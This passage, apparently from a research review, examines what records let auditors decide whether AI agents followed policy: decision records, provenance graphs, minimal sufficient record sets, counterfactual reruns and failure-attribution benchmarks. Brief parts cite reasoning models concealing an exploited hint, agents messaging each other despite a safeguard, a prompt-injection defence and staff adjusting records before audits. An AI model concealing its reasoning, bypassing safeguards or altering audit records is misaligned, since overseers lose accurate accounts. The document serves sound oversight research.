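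The method has not had a real test. The paper suggests planting known violations in a complete set of records, deleting fields or whole logs, and measuring how often auditors reach the right verdict and how long they take. Until someone does this, it is unclear how often two auditors would fill in the four elements the same way, and every later step depends on those elements.

### What the deciding record has to contain

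In states D and E, the auditor could have reached a verdict with a little more information. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) tries to describe in general what such information must be. It covers yes-or-no findings about specific events and excludes judgements such as whether a system is fair or robust. Under its criterion, an auditor can reach a yes-or-no finding from a record only if the record contains two things. The first is a typing, which assigns events to the categories the law or policy uses, such as "protected data" or "external recipient". The second is the relation on which the finding depends, for example that one message derived from another, or that a permission was valid when the agent used it.

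Janssen applies this to four findings and compares each with a plain action log, which records what happened, when, and whether the system permitted it:

| Finding | What the plain log shows | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the controlled environment? | The agent sent something | Whether the content was protected, and whether the channel led outside |
| Was a human able to intervene? | The action ran | Who had authority to stop it, and whether there was time |
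| Did the information barrier hold? | One agent read a file and another sent a message | Whether the message derived from the file, and which side of the barrier each was on |
| Was delegated authority valid when used? | The agent used it | Whether someone had granted it for this purpose and not withdrawn it |

The records for tx-19 pass this test. They classify the recipient as external and the approval as a person's, and they link the approval to the right file, the right recipient and a time before the email was sent. The surviving records for tx-31 don't link the email to any grant of approval.

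The information barrier is a harder test. The organisation lets Agent A read a deal room, which contains confidential information about a transaction, and lets Agent B send messages to a trading desk. But information from the deal room must not reach the desk.

Suppose the log has four entries. Agent A reads a file in the deal room at 9:00 and saves a note to a shared folder at 9:10. Agent B opens the note at 9:20 and messages the desk at 9:30. The sequence looks suspicious, but the log would be the same if the note were about booking a meeting room.

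The auditor needs both the typing and the relation to establish the breach. If only the typing is added, the deal room is marked as confidential and the desk as off limits, so she knows what kind of flow to look for but not whether it happened. If only the relation is added, she can follow the content through links showing that the note drew on the file and the message drew on the note, but she doesn't know that it crossed a barrier.

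Showing that the barrier held is harder. Finding no link is reassuring only if the record would have captured every route by which information could travel. Janssen lists several routes it might miss, including a summary that destroys the trail and a person who copies something from one screen to another. The March emails present a similar problem, since any number of good emails may not settle the matter, though a single bad one does.

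Sometimes a much simpler record is enough. If agent B sent its only message at 8:30, before agent A first opened the deal room, nothing A read there could have reached the desk in that message. An auditor who knows which folder is the deal room and trusts the log to be complete needs only the times. The criterion still holds, because it concerns whether a record is enough to answer the question in every case within its scope. But the example suggests checking the times before trying anything more elaborate.

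Requiring both features also seems too strong as stated, because Janssen's planned experiment allows for a finding that depends on typing but not on a relation. The core of the argument is close to a truism, since a record cannot settle a finding if it lacks the facts the finding depends on. Janssen acknowledges that the criterion may be trivial if logs already contain these features.

The experiment would help to settle this. Three panels of practitioners would judge the same cases, one from a plain log, one from a log with links, and one from a log with links and legal categories. Panelists could answer "cannot determine". If the first panel did as well as the third on findings that depend on a relation, the criterion would be false or trivial. Janssen fixed the protocol but reported no results.

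Nian and colleagues propose measuring the fraction of an organisation's rules for which its records are enough to determine whether the rule was followed. A firm designing a log could estimate this fraction before anything goes wrong by working out which fields each rule needs. The measure covers only rules that a program can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval". It would not help with a rule against disclosing identifying information, because somebody has to read the text to apply that rule.

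### Questions nobody foresaw

People often complain about things that no policy covers. The recipient of tx-23 might complain that the attachment named one of the firm's clients. P-7 concerns who approved the email, not what the attachment contains, so the March claim doesn't help.

However, the definition requires the four elements to be in place before the verdict, not before the event. On the day the complaint arrives, the auditor can still write a new claim that the file sent as tx-23 did not name a client. The gateway kept the file's hash but not the file. If the firm still has the document, she can compute its hash to confirm that it is the file that was sent, and then read it. The gateway's hash was kept to check approvals, but here it also helps her test a claim about the file's contents. If the firm has deleted the document, she cannot work out what it contained from the hash alone,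 and the claim is undecidable.

So a claim can be written late if the records it needs exist, but writing it cannot bring back a record that nobody made. Firms can reduce the risk of missing records by keeping some material without a specific question in mind. Brömme includes a category for discussions and reasons that "may later be relevant", though keeping them takes resources.

Records can also turn up late. To handle this, Garg and colleagues designed an algorithm that checks the parts of a policy that the current log can settle and returns a "residual policy" of the conditions that remain open. When the log grows, perhaps because someone merges in records from another system, the auditor checks only the residual policy. The researchers proved that any extended log satisfies the original policy exactly when it satisfies the residual one. For tx-31, the residual question would be whether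 a valid grant existed, and the auditor could answer it months later from a recovered backup of the grant log.

Some questions stay open even when they have been foreseen. Garg and colleagues examined 84 clauses about disclosing patient information in HIPAA, the American health privacy law. They estimated that a program could check every condition in 17 of them and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24. Many of the remaining conditions concern questions like whether a hospital believed a death was suspicious. A person has to supply that answer, and an ordinary message log will not contain it.

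When claims are written late, people may choose them to fit the records. After tx-23, the firm might say that it had always meant to count chat confirmations as approvals. Under the IAASB's rules for assurance work, an accountant may not agree to change the terms of an engagement without a reasonable justification, and after a change she still may not disregard the evidence she already had. An auditor of agents could follow the same rule by keeping the verdict on the original claim and reporting the new claim next to it.

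The Hugging Face attack shows what this approach can and cannot do. If someone at OpenAI had written down the claim that "no agent in this test exchanges messages with another", what responders learned on 27 June would have contradicted it. They might still have let the run continue, but they would have had to explain why a failed safeguard was acceptable.

The approach would have helped less in discovering that a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July, because probably nobody would have written a claim about that in advance. Somebody had to read the records without knowing what they would find before they could ask a precise question. A reviewer who finds a pattern this way should try to check it against other records, because the ones that suggested it will fit her explanation whether or not it is right.

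## What should the record of a single decision contain?

A firm can decide in advance what to record each time its agent settles a doubtful case, even though it cannot foresee every claim that someone will later want to check. Most logs leave out how the agent got from the evidence to its decision.

Suppose the customer in the refund example had also written that she was away when the courier left her parcel with a neighbour 41 days ago, and that she collected it 25 days ago. The refund policy allows 30 days "from delivery" and doesn't define delivery. Her request is late if the 30 days run from the courier's handover, but in time if they run from the day she collected the parcel. The trace would contain her message, the courier's date, the policy, the model's statement that the order was past the limit, and the refusal. None of its eleven entries would show that there were two ways to count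 the days, or that the agent had picked one.

*Record Sufficiency*, by Amadeus Brandes, is about this missing step. It deals with cases where somebody claims that a thing should have a certain status, such as "refundable", and neither inspecting the thing nor mechanically applying an agreed rule settles the claim. A person, a body or a rule then decides, and people who were not there rely on the result. They often read too much into it, for example by taking "accepted" on a dataset label to mean "true", or "released" on an image to mean "cleared for any use".

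### Four uses and ten questions

The paper calls a decision record sufficient if it is true and lets a reader do four things with nothing but the record and the items it cites. The reader can explain why the status was assigned, bound it (work out what it may be relied on for), re-derive the decision or see exactly why that is impossible, and challenge it. Brandes argues from these uses to ten questions. For the refusal, the shop's answers might be:

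| Question | Answer for the refund refusal | Uses that need it |
|---|---|---|
| What was asserted, and by whom? | The customer asserted that the shop owed her a refund on this order | Explain, re-derive, challenge |
| Why was it not already settled? | The courier's date makes the request late and her own date doesn't; the policy doesn't define delivery | Explain, bound |
| On what material was it decided? | Her message, the order lookup, the refund policy and the shipping check | Explain, re-derive, challenge |
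| Who or what decided? | The support agent, which the customer service manager has authorised to refuse refunds | Explain, challenge |
| Under which rule, applied how? | Version 7, 30-day limit, counted from the courier's delivery; 41 is more than 30 | Explain, re-derive, challenge |
| What status resulted, and where and how long does it hold? | No refund on this order, unless a reviewer changes the decision | All four |
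| What does the status not establish? | That the goods have no fault, or that she has no rights under consumer law | Bound |
| What must stay true for it to hold? | The courier's date is correct | Bound, challenge |
| Can the decision be re-derived? | The arithmetic can; the agent might choose the other date if it ran again | Re-derive |
| On what grounds and where can it be challenged? | A wrong date, or a wrong reading of "delivery"; write to the complaints team | Challenge |

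The paper justifies each question with a removal test, which leaves that question blank in a record that answers the other nine and checks which of the four uses fails. If the shop's record omitted that the refusal depended on the courier's date, a reader could still explain the refusal. But if the courier corrected the date a month later, the record would not show that the refusal no longer stood. *Work Agents* (2026) describes a harness that guards against this kind of problem. When an agent recomputes a growth rate for a report, the harness records which figures the agent compared and why it judged them comparable, so a later revision of the figures can reopen the decision.

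The removal test is weaker than it looks because the uses are defined in terms of some of the questions. For example, a reader counts as able to re-derive a decision if the record explains why nobody can repeat it, so a question about repetition is necessary almost by definition. The test also doesn't show that ten questions are enough, as the paper acknowledges. Nobody has yet tested whether readers do better with such a record than with an ordinary log.

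The shop can also use the second question to decide when a decision record is unnecessary. In the original version of the example, nobody disputed the date, 41 was more than 30, and an event log was enough. Even in disputed cases, several answers would be the same for every refusal, such as who authorised the agent and where to complain. The shop could write these once and have each record cite them. The harder problem is that the agent has to notice the dispute. If it takes "delivery" to mean the courier's date without considering the alternative, it will treat the case as routine and write no decision record.

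### What a machine can check

The paper separates four properties that people easily run together:

- Conformance means that the record has the right form. Its fields are filled in, its dates are in a possible order, and the evidence its rule calls for is on its list. A program can check this.
- Adequacy means that the answers are specific enough to use. "Contact the responsible reviewer" fills the field for challenges but may not help anyone. Judging this takes a reader.
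- Fidelity means that the record is true. The agent did consider the listed material, and the cited rule is the one it applied. Checking this takes something outside the record.
- Merits are whether the decision was right.

A sufficient record must be adequate and faithful, but the decision it documents need not be right. If the shop's record gives both dates and shows that the agent counted from the courier's date, a reviewer who thinks this unfair can see exactly what to overturn. A record that leaves out the neighbour may look just as complete, and nobody could discover the omission from the record alone.

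A program can sometimes check more than conformance if it has a second source to compare with. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) specifies a server that checks an agent's explanation of a tool call against the server's own policy and evidence. The server denies the call if its policy forbids the action and the agent claims something more permissive, or if the evidence has changed since the agent cited it. The shop could write a program to check that 41 is more than 30, but the program couldn't decide what "delivery" ought to mean.

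Brandes tested four conformance checks on three invented records, about a dataset label, the release of an image and a change to a clinical trial's registry entry, and on 164 variants of them with one defect each. Schema validation, which tests whether a record has the required parts in the required format, rejected all 51 variants that lacked a required section but none of the other 113, which had blank answers, missing specialist fields or parts that contradicted each other. The other three checks caught all 113. These counts are weak evidence about real records, because the same person wrote the records, the defects and the checks, and designed the 113 to pass schema validation.

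Schema validation accepted a record in which all 19 fields that answer the ten questions were blank. The five example records that came with the schema passed every check, but they all gave the same instructions for challenging a decision, even though one record was about a dataset label and another about admitting software. Requiring the field had produced boilerplate, even in examples meant to show how to fill it in.

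Two more records were built to defeat the checks. For the first, Brandes rewrote a true record of a split vote on a label to show a unanimous vote. It passed all four checks and read well, and only an outside source such as the annotation platform's log would have exposed it. The second was a truthful record of a wrong decision. The rule covered only changes made to a trial after enrolment began, but the system had flagged an earlier change as important because it never compared the date of the change with the date enrolment began. This record also passed every check, but it contained both dates, so a reader could find the mistake by comparing them.

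### Real statements of reasons

The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires something close to a decision record. A hosting provider that restricts someone's content or account must give that person a statement of reasons. Online platforms also send these statements to a public database, which listed more than 4.7 billion of them in November 2026.

*Record Sufficiency* checks the database's 35 fields against its ten questions. The format fully covers four: what material the platform relied on, who decided, under which rule, and what restriction resulted. It partly covers two, because it doesn't record the original assertion separately and its only field for stating a limit is a yes-or-no field for marking that the content is not considered illegal. It has no field for why the matter was unsettled, what the restriction depends on, whether anyone can re-derive it, or how to challenge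 it. The last gap affects only the public copy, because the law requires the statement sent to the affected person to include information about redress.

Platforms may also leave an available field unused. The paper examined 25 real statements from 25 platforms, and in 18 of them no free text explained why the item broke the rule, although the format has a field for that explanation. Brandes had expected most statements to give it in full. Free text touched on the four missing questions in only two statements. One platform had entered the French word for "empty" in the required field for the facts, and another admitted that it had copied in a date so that the statement would upload.

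A language model coded the statements and Brandes checked its grades, but no independent person repeated the coding. A stricter standard for what counts as a reason was adopted after 13 statements had been read. Under that standard, "because it contains pre-owned products" doesn't qualify, and the number of statements without a reason rises from 18 to 24. The paper's main result uses the original standard. Because 23 of the 25 statements came from a single day, neither figure is a good estimate for the whole database, but both suggest that adding a field for reasons is easier than getting reasons entered in it.

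### Formats made for agents

Nian and colleagues approach the problem from the auditor's side. They ask what she needs before she can reach a verdict on an agent's action, and arrive at five dimensions:

| Dimension | What the auditor needs to establish |
|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What the agent did, in enough detail to reconstruct it |
| Lifecycle coverage | What happened around the action, including retries, approvals and handovers |
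| Policy checkability | Whether the action complied with a stated rule |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible, from the user through the agents to the tool |
| Evidence integrity | Whether anyone could have altered the record unnoticed |

Part of the support for the framework comes from a test of Aegis, a program that intercepts an agent's tool calls, applies the operator's policies and writes a signed record of each call. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so delay is a poor reason not to keep records, at least of this kind. Aegis records the immediate caller but not the whole chain of responsibility behind it.

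Researchers also tested what an auditor can recover when the logs are gone, by having each agent leave a hidden statistical pattern in its choice of words. In groups of four to six agents, an auditor with the key could attribute 82% to 87% of the tokens to the right agent. In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, agent-level attribution was only 22% to 24%, compared with at most 4% for rival methods. At best, the pattern shows which agent wrote a passage, and it can't replace a lost approval or show which policy applied.

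The researchers built all these tools themselves and have not yet fully audited any one system. Their framework also covers less of the decision itself than the ten questions do. The shop's log could score well on all five dimensions without showing that "delivery" could mean two things.

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes a control layer that rules on each action before the agent takes it. One part, the "reasoning plane", makes the ruling, and four others carry it out in the network, the identity system, the computer running the agent, and the data store. Each ruling produces an evidence record with six parts:

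- The principal is the full chain of people and agents through which authority passed, with the permissions each one held.
- The decision is what the control layer ruled. It can allow or deny an action, but also narrow the agent's permissions, change the action's details or send it to a person.
- The policy clauses are the rules behind the ruling.
- The enforcement status shows whether each of the four parts did as instructed.
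- Correlation identifiers link the record to others from the same task.
- A cryptographic binding makes later changes detectable.

This record shows why the control layer let the agent act, which may differ greatly from the agent's own reason for acting. For the refund, it could show that the shop had authorised the agent to refuse customers and that a clause permitted the message. But the agent chose between the two delivery dates internally, and none of the record's six parts covers that choice.

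Tallam also argues that an auditor can reproduce each ruling from the record, but the record's six parts leave out the session history, which the ruling procedure takes as an input. A policy might, for example, forbid an agent to send anything outside the company once it has read a confidential file. Whether a given email is allowed then depends on what the agent read earlier, and the auditor would have to piece that together from other records. In 1,000 synthetic workflows, Tallam's reconstruction from incomplete sets of records never ruled out an action that had taken place. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one implementation tested on artificial cases.

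*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) comes closer to recording the reasoning. Its format has fields for an assertion, the evidence for it, the "warrants" that connect the two, the "defeaters" that would undermine it, and anything missing. An agent must have a record with a verdict before it saves a memory or proceeds with a plan. The verdict is only advice, and any system that acts on it must add its action to the record. In the refund case, the assumption that delivery means the courier's handover would be a warrant, so a reader could see and dispute it. The paper reports no experiments, and it is still unclear whether a model would write the assumption down.

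| Format | Answers at least in part | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Five dimensions (Nian and colleagues) | Material, decider, rule, result | Why it was unsettled, limits, dependencies, re-derivation, challenge |
| Evidence record (Tallam) | Decider and source of authority, rule, result, expiry of permissions | Why it was unsettled, the evidence weighed, limits, challenge; re-derivation needs the session history |
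| TRACE (Chang and Chang) | Assertion, doubts, material, reasoning, what would overturn it | Authority, how long the status holds, limits, challenge |

None of the three has a place to record what the decision does not establish or where someone can challenge it, probably because their designers had in mind auditors and engineers, who need those answers less than a customer does. Recording what a decision does not establish has a precedent, since Brömme already attaches a statement of limits to evidence about agents.

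*Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) uses demonstration data to show how briefly a record can explain a changed decision. A system had to label the cause of a machine's fault and scored two candidates, a sensor at 0.91 and a mechanical linkage at 0.84. A reviewer rejected one argument because its source excluded the machine's serial number, and added another because replacing the sensor had not fixed the fault. The sensor's score fell to −1.02, and the reviewer authorised the linkage label. The sample record keeps the scores from before and after the review and a one-line reason for each of the reviewer's three steps, so a reader can see that the original choice was close and what changed it.

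### Why reasons have to be written at the time

When an American court reviews a government agency's decision, it considers the grounds the agency gave when it acted. *Record Sufficiency* traces this rule from a Supreme Court judgment of 1943 to one of 2020. The 2020 judgment let an agency elaborate later on its original reasons but not supply new ones. The court reasoned that this keeps agencies accountable and spares the people who sue them from having to respond to changing reasons. If the original explanation is too thin to review, the remedy is to get a fuller one from the agency. European Union courts also treat inadequate reasons as a defect, separate from whether the decision was lawful.

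These rules bind public bodies, but a shop has the same temptation to change its reason afterwards. Suppose the customer complains and someone then notices that the goods had been worn, which would have been a stronger ground for refusing. By analogy with the American rule, the shop could later explain why it counted from the courier's date, but it could not present the worn goods as the reason it refused her.

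An agent's later explanations are even less reliable. If the shop asks the model two months afterwards why it refused, the model has no memory of the run. It can read the trace and produce a plausible account, but so could a model that had no part in the decision.

A reason written at the time of the decision may also be false. Chang and Chang cite research in which reasoning models that had exploited a hint usually did not mention it in their visible reasoning. An early record still helps because it commits the shop to one reason before anyone knows what the complaint will be. To enforce early recording, one of Brandes's checks flags any record made more than 24 hours after the decision. But the check relies on a timestamp in the same record, so someone writing a late record can backdate it.

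### When people adjust the record

*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Fifty-eight said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those 58 considered the changes positive. One respondent said that employees had become more serious about documenting what was relevant. But 23 of the 100 reported that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping, and 16 said their organisation had to record things it would rather not.

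One survey respondent said colleagues had made mass changes to information before an audit so that it met their performance targets, then reversed the changes afterwards. The researchers also list other possible manipulations, such as shifting the timing of entries, classifying events favourably or falsifying records. *Record Sufficiency* says respondents described these, but the survey paper presents them only as possibilities. The survey's evidence that such manipulation happens is one person's account, which doesn't show how common it is. The respondents were recruited through an online platform and most had no more than five years' experience, so they may not have seen everything that goes on before an audit.

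Detailed decision records could make the temptation worse, because an employee has more statements to worry about and more fields to adjust. In the case the respondent described, an auditor checking only the current values would have found nothing wrong, either during the audit or after it. With a log that kept every earlier value, she would have seen the same entries change twice.

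## How can the records behind one decision be found?

Few agents write such a full record of their decisions, so an auditor usually has to pick out the relevant entries from the trace. Which entries she needs depends on whether she is asking what caused the decision or what justifies it.

In the refund example, suppose the policy lets the agent make exceptions to the 30-day limit, and the customer history includes a staff remark: "returns a lot, be firm". The delivery date and the policy justify the refusal because they show the shop was entitled to refuse. The remark doesn't justify it, since nothing in the policy concerns frequent returns. But it may have caused the refusal, if the agent would otherwise have made an exception. An auditor checking compliance with the policy can ignore the remark, but an auditor checking whether the shop treats its customers equally has to consider it.

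Wang and colleagues judge whether a record supports a conclusion by reading the two together, so a record can count as support even if the agent never saw it. Reading can't show whether a record influenced a step. Testing that usually requires a rerun with the record removed or changed.

An auditor can look for the records behind a decision by following links in the trace, by working out which records are enough to establish a finding, or by rerunning the decision with something changed.

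### Following the links back

A provenance graph maps one run. Its nodes are the steps the agent took and the material those steps used or produced, such as documents, tool results and messages. Its arrows show how the nodes are related. An auditor can start at the refusal and follow the arrows back to everything that fed into it. The harness can log many of these arrows itself, because it supplies each step's inputs and receives its outputs.

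In the refund trace, walking back from the refusal hardly narrows the search. Each call includes all the earlier results, so the model has received almost everything by the time of the refusal. If the harness also passes failed calls back to the model, the walk reaches entries 1 to 8 of the eleven and leaves out only the gateway's delivery record and the token and timing figures. The method is more useful when several agents divide the work and each receives only part of the material.

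An arrow of this kind shows only that the model received an input, which it may not have used. A step may receive ten documents and depend on one. Following the arrows therefore finds more records than the decision depended on, though it shouldn't miss any input that the harness logged.

Wang and colleagues define a projection, a rule that turns the full graph into a smaller "evidence view". It keeps arrows showing that one item supports another, contradicts it, makes it unusable, or is the source of its content. It drops arrows that show only what a step received or produced, or what caused what. It then adds "candidate" arrows where content could have passed from a document to a claim through the dropped steps and nobody has yet judged whether the document supports the claim.

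Their worked example is an agent that answers a question. It combines a retrieved passage with a stored memory to form a claim, uses the claim to write an argument for a tool, calls the tool, and bases its answer on the tool's output. New evidence later contradicts the memory, and the agent revises its answer. The graph has 20 arrows:

| What happens to the arrows | Number | What they show |
|---|---|---|
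| Kept | 7 | The passage supports the claim and is a source of its content; the memory supports the claim; the tool argument comes from the claim; the tool's output supports the answer; the new evidence contradicts the memory and makes the claim unusable |
| Dropped | 13 | What each step received and produced; what triggered the retrieval, the tool call and the later change to the memory; the tool call's dependence on its argument; the replacement of the old answer |
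| Added as candidates | 4 | The passage, the memory, the claim and the tool argument may each have contributed to the answer |

The evidence view has 11 arrows, which show an auditor that a discredited memory may have reached the answer. They don't show that the claim led the agent to call the tool, or that the call depended on the argument. If the tool had made a payment, the auditor would need the arrows for those two links to explain why the agent paid. She also can't reconstruct the full graph from the evidence view, because runs that reach the same claims from the same evidence by different routes have the same view.

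The evidence view can also omit the staff remark's possible influence if the harness stores the whole customer history as a single node. The delivery date in that node supports the refusal, so the graph already has a support arrow from the history to the refusal, and the rule adds no candidate arrow between them. If the harness stored the remark as a separate node, the rule would add a candidate arrow and the auditor would know to investigate it. The evidence view therefore depends on how finely the harness divides its records, which somebody probably decided for other reasons.

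### Working out which records are enough

An auditor can also start with the finding. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (Han, 2026) uses three verdicts much like those for the March claim. A violation is supported if it occurred in every history that fits the records, ruled out if it occurred in none of them, and unknown otherwise.

A set of records is *sufficient* for a finding if the finding holds in every history that fits those records. A sufficient set is *minimal* if removing any one record makes it insufficient. A *supporting record* is one that belongs to at least one minimal set.

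If the refusal itself is taken as given, the order lookup and the policy are sufficient to support the finding that the shop's policy allowed it. The customer history and the policy are also sufficient, because the history repeats the delivery date. Both pairs are minimal, so the order lookup, the policy and the customer history are all supporting records. The other eight entries are unnecessary for this finding.

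Removing one entry at a time and checking whether the finding still holds identifies only the records that belong to *every* minimal set, so it misses any fact that appears twice. In the shop's case, the finding becomes undecidable without the policy. It still holds if either the order lookup or the customer history is removed, because the other also contains the date. The test therefore picks out only the policy. If the shop then deleted the other two entries, it would lose the date and could no longer show that the refusal was allowed.

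The auditor can avoid this by removing one entry at a time and checking whether the finding still holds. If it does, the entry stays out, and if not, she puts it back. After 11 checks she has a minimal set. Working from entry 1 to entry 11 leaves the policy and the customer history, while working from entry 11 to entry 1 leaves the policy and the order lookup. Finding every minimal set can take much longer, because 11 entries have 2,048 possible combinations.

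This procedure works because, as Han proves, removing records can turn a definite verdict into "unknown" but can't reverse it. Each record rules out some histories. Removing a record can make some of those histories possible again, but every history that was possible before remains possible. If the finding held in all the earlier histories, it may fail in some of the restored ones, which would make the verdict unknown. It can't fail in every possible history, because it still holds in the earlier ones.

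One condition of the proof is that a missing record counts as evidence only if the log is complete, which is the rule that left tx-31 undecidable. Suppose someone deleted the grant for tx-19, the email that complied with the firm's policy, and still presented the grant log as complete. An auditor might then conclude that nobody had approved the email, and her verdict would change from compliance to violation. Han's result protects a reader who knows that records are missing, but it doesn't protect her against secret deletions.

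The records must also be consistent. If the order lookup showed that the delivery was 41 days ago and the customer history showed 21 days ago, Han's method would report a faulty measurement and give no verdict. An auditor who had extracted only the order lookup and the policy would find the refusal justified and miss the conflict. She should therefore check the whole trace for contradictions before relying on a small part of it.

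For the refund, checking whether a set is sufficient is simple arithmetic. In other cases somebody has to judge whether another history could have left the same records, and language models are not reliable at this. Han gave a DeepSeek model records from test runs, then gave it the same records with some removed. With a general prompt, the model did badly:

- After Han removed the records that settled the question, the model still gave a definite verdict in 576 of 768 cases.
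- Its verdict switched between "supported" and "ruled out" in 138 of 1,152 comparisons, which the proof shows should never happen.
- It changed its verdict in 125 of 384 cases when Han removed only irrelevant records.

A prompt that stated the rules did much better. The model gave an unjustified definite verdict in 53 of 533 cases, never reversed one in 748 comparisons, and was unaffected by irrelevant deletions in all 287 pairs it completed. But it returned usable answers for only 78% of the material, and most of the gaps were in cases where a violation had occurred, so Han treats the comparison as inconclusive. When the same prompt was used on records from a system that other developers had built, the verdict was unchanged after irrelevant deletions in only 13 of 28 pairs. A firm that uses a model to sort its records could easily run this check on its own logs by deleting something irrelevant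 and seeing whether the verdict changes.

### Running the decision again

Neither method can establish that the staff remark caused the refusal. To establish that, the shop has to rerun the decision without the remark.

Suppose the shop restores the text that the model had received when it began to consider the case, and runs the agent from that point 200 times. It then does the same with one thing changed. The numbers here are invented:

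| Change to what the model receives | Refusals in 200 runs | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 184 | 92% |
| Staff remark removed | 118 | 59% |
| Delivery date removed from the order lookup | 182 | 91% |
| Delivery date removed from the customer history | 184 | 92% |
| Delivery date removed from both | 96 | 48% |

Without the remark, the refusal rate falls by 33 percentage points, plus or minus about eight, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the shop had run each version only five times, it might have seen five refusals with the remark and three without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

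The comparison shows that the remark makes a refusal more likely in this situation, but it doesn't prove that the remark caused this customer's refusal, because the agent often refuses without it. The agent refuses in 92 of 100 runs with the remark and 59 of 100 without it, so the remark must have caused at least 33 of the 92 refusals. It can have caused at most 41, because the agent grants the refund in only 41 of 100 runs without the remark. Leaving sampling error aside, the chance that this customer would have received the refund without the remark is therefore between 36% (33/92) and 45% (41/92).

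In principle, the shop could get a definite answer for the single case. A model uses random numbers to choose each word. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) describes a system that keeps the random numbers from the original run and reuses them with a changed prompt, so that differences in the model's output come from the prompt. The system still has to estimate chance events outside the model. The shop would also have needed to log the random numbers during the original run, and none of its eleven entries contains them.

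The delivery date causes the same problem here as it did with sufficient sets. Removing either copy alone changes almost nothing, but removing both cuts the refusal rate to 48%. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) studies search agents by deleting one of the ten documents a search returned and replaying the run from there, so it could likewise miss a fact that two of the documents contain.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) handles such cases with Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing credit among contributors. The method starts with both dates missing and restores them in each possible order. Restoring the order lookup's date first raises the refusal rate from 48% to 92%, a gain of 44 points. Restoring it second raises the rate from 91% to 92%, a gain of 1 point. Its share is the average of the two gains, 22.5 points. The date in the customer history gets 21.5 points by the same method, and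 the two shares add up to the full 44-point increase.

The number of runs needed grows quickly, because each extra input doubles the number of combinations. The eight entries that the model may have received have 256 combinations, so testing each one 200 times would take 51,200 runs. *Causal Agent Replay* therefore samples within a fixed budget. In an artificial test where two steps jointly produced the outcome, it correctly gave them shares of 0.44 and 0.45 and a third step almost nothing. This test checks the calculation, but real agents may be much messier.

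A rerun also needs a comparison, because an agent that failed once may succeed on a second attempt without any correction. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tests whether a step caused a failure by restoring the state just before it, replacing the agent's action, and letting the agent continue five times. It then replays the *original* action five times from the same point as a placebo. Without the placebo, a researcher would credit the correction with any success. With five runs on each side, the measured rates move in steps of 20 percentage points, so this design can detect large effects but not small ones.

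Han used reruns to test whether breaking a rule changes the result. In one set of tasks, several agents supplied reports, and a rule required the system to count two copies of the same story once. Han continued each run from the same point with the rule working, broken and restored. With the rule broken, the system still answered correctly in 43 of 72 runs, and in 58 of 72 when the model was allowed to write more. In one of these runs, the agent that combined the reports had spotted the duplicates itself. An auditor checking the rule should report all 72 violations, although one explaining a correct answer would have no reason to mention them. An auditor who opened only the traces of wrong answers would miss most of the violations.

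### What can go wrong with a rerun

The shop has to choose where to restart the run, and a late restart can hide a cause. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied hints that changed a model's answer although its written reasoning never mentioned them. The influence built up gradually during the reasoning and persisted after the researchers removed the hint. If the staff remark had already influenced a few sentences the agent wrote about the customer, deleting the remark just before the final decision would understate its effect. The shop should restart from where the customer history first reached the model.

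Six months after the refusal, the provider may have withdrawn the original model, and rerunning the case on a newer model would show only what that model would do. The shop might not even know which model it had used, because its trace records the version of the prompt but not of the model. The shop could run several hundred old cases through the newer model to see how often the decisions match. A poor match would rule out the newer model as a substitute, but even a good match would be weaker evidence than it seems, because two models can reach the same decisions for different reasons.

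Tool calls also make a decision hard to replay. If the agent repeats the shipping check today, it gets today's status, and if it repeats the refusal, the customer gets another email. *ReplayRCA* avoids these problems by working only in test environments that always respond in the same way, unlike the systems most businesses run on. Before it changes anything, it checks that every recorded response comes back identical.

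Outside such environments, the usual solution is to replay saved responses and block any real action. *AgentSentry* (2026), a defence against malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, does this with four versions of the same step. Each version pairs the user's request, either as written or masked, with the tool's response, either as received or cleaned. If cleaning the response changes what the agent proposes but masking the request does not, the response probably prompted the action.

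The changed run may take a new path for which no response was saved. Without the staff remark, the agent might look up the customer's loyalty status, which the original run never did, so there would be no response to replay. *AgentSentry* marks any version that it can't construct as unavailable. The shop should similarly report how many of its 200 runs ended because a response was missing. If it left those runs out without reporting them, the remaining runs would be the ones that behaved most like the original, and the shop would underestimate the remark's effect.

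Finally, an edited input may be unlike anything the agent normally receives. If the shop deleted the refund policy, the agent's instructions would refer to a policy it couldn't consult. The agent might refuse because it was confused, and the refusal rate would be weak evidence of how the policy affects ordinary cases. Macar and colleagues found a related problem when they changed a model's reasoning. Inserting text that the model had not written produced small and unstable effects, compared with letting the model write a new continuation. A better test of the staff remark would replace it with a neutral remark of the kind that customer histories usually contain.

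### How often readers find the step that went wrong

Reruns are expensive, so researchers have tested whether a model can find the cause of a failure by reading the trace alone. The best-known test, Who&When (2025), contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents based on GPT-4o, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026). Each run is labeled with the step that caused the failure. *Causal Agent Replay* reports that the best accuracy at identifying that step is about 14%.

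Current models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested several of them on the two parts of Who&When:

| Model | Correct step, short runs (9 steps on average) | Correct step, long runs (29 steps on average) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 36% |
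| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43% | 29% |

The percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so the ranking of the models means little. One answer on the long runs changes a model's score by almost four points. Models were better at naming the *agent* responsible, and Claude Opus 5 did so correctly in 82% of the long runs.

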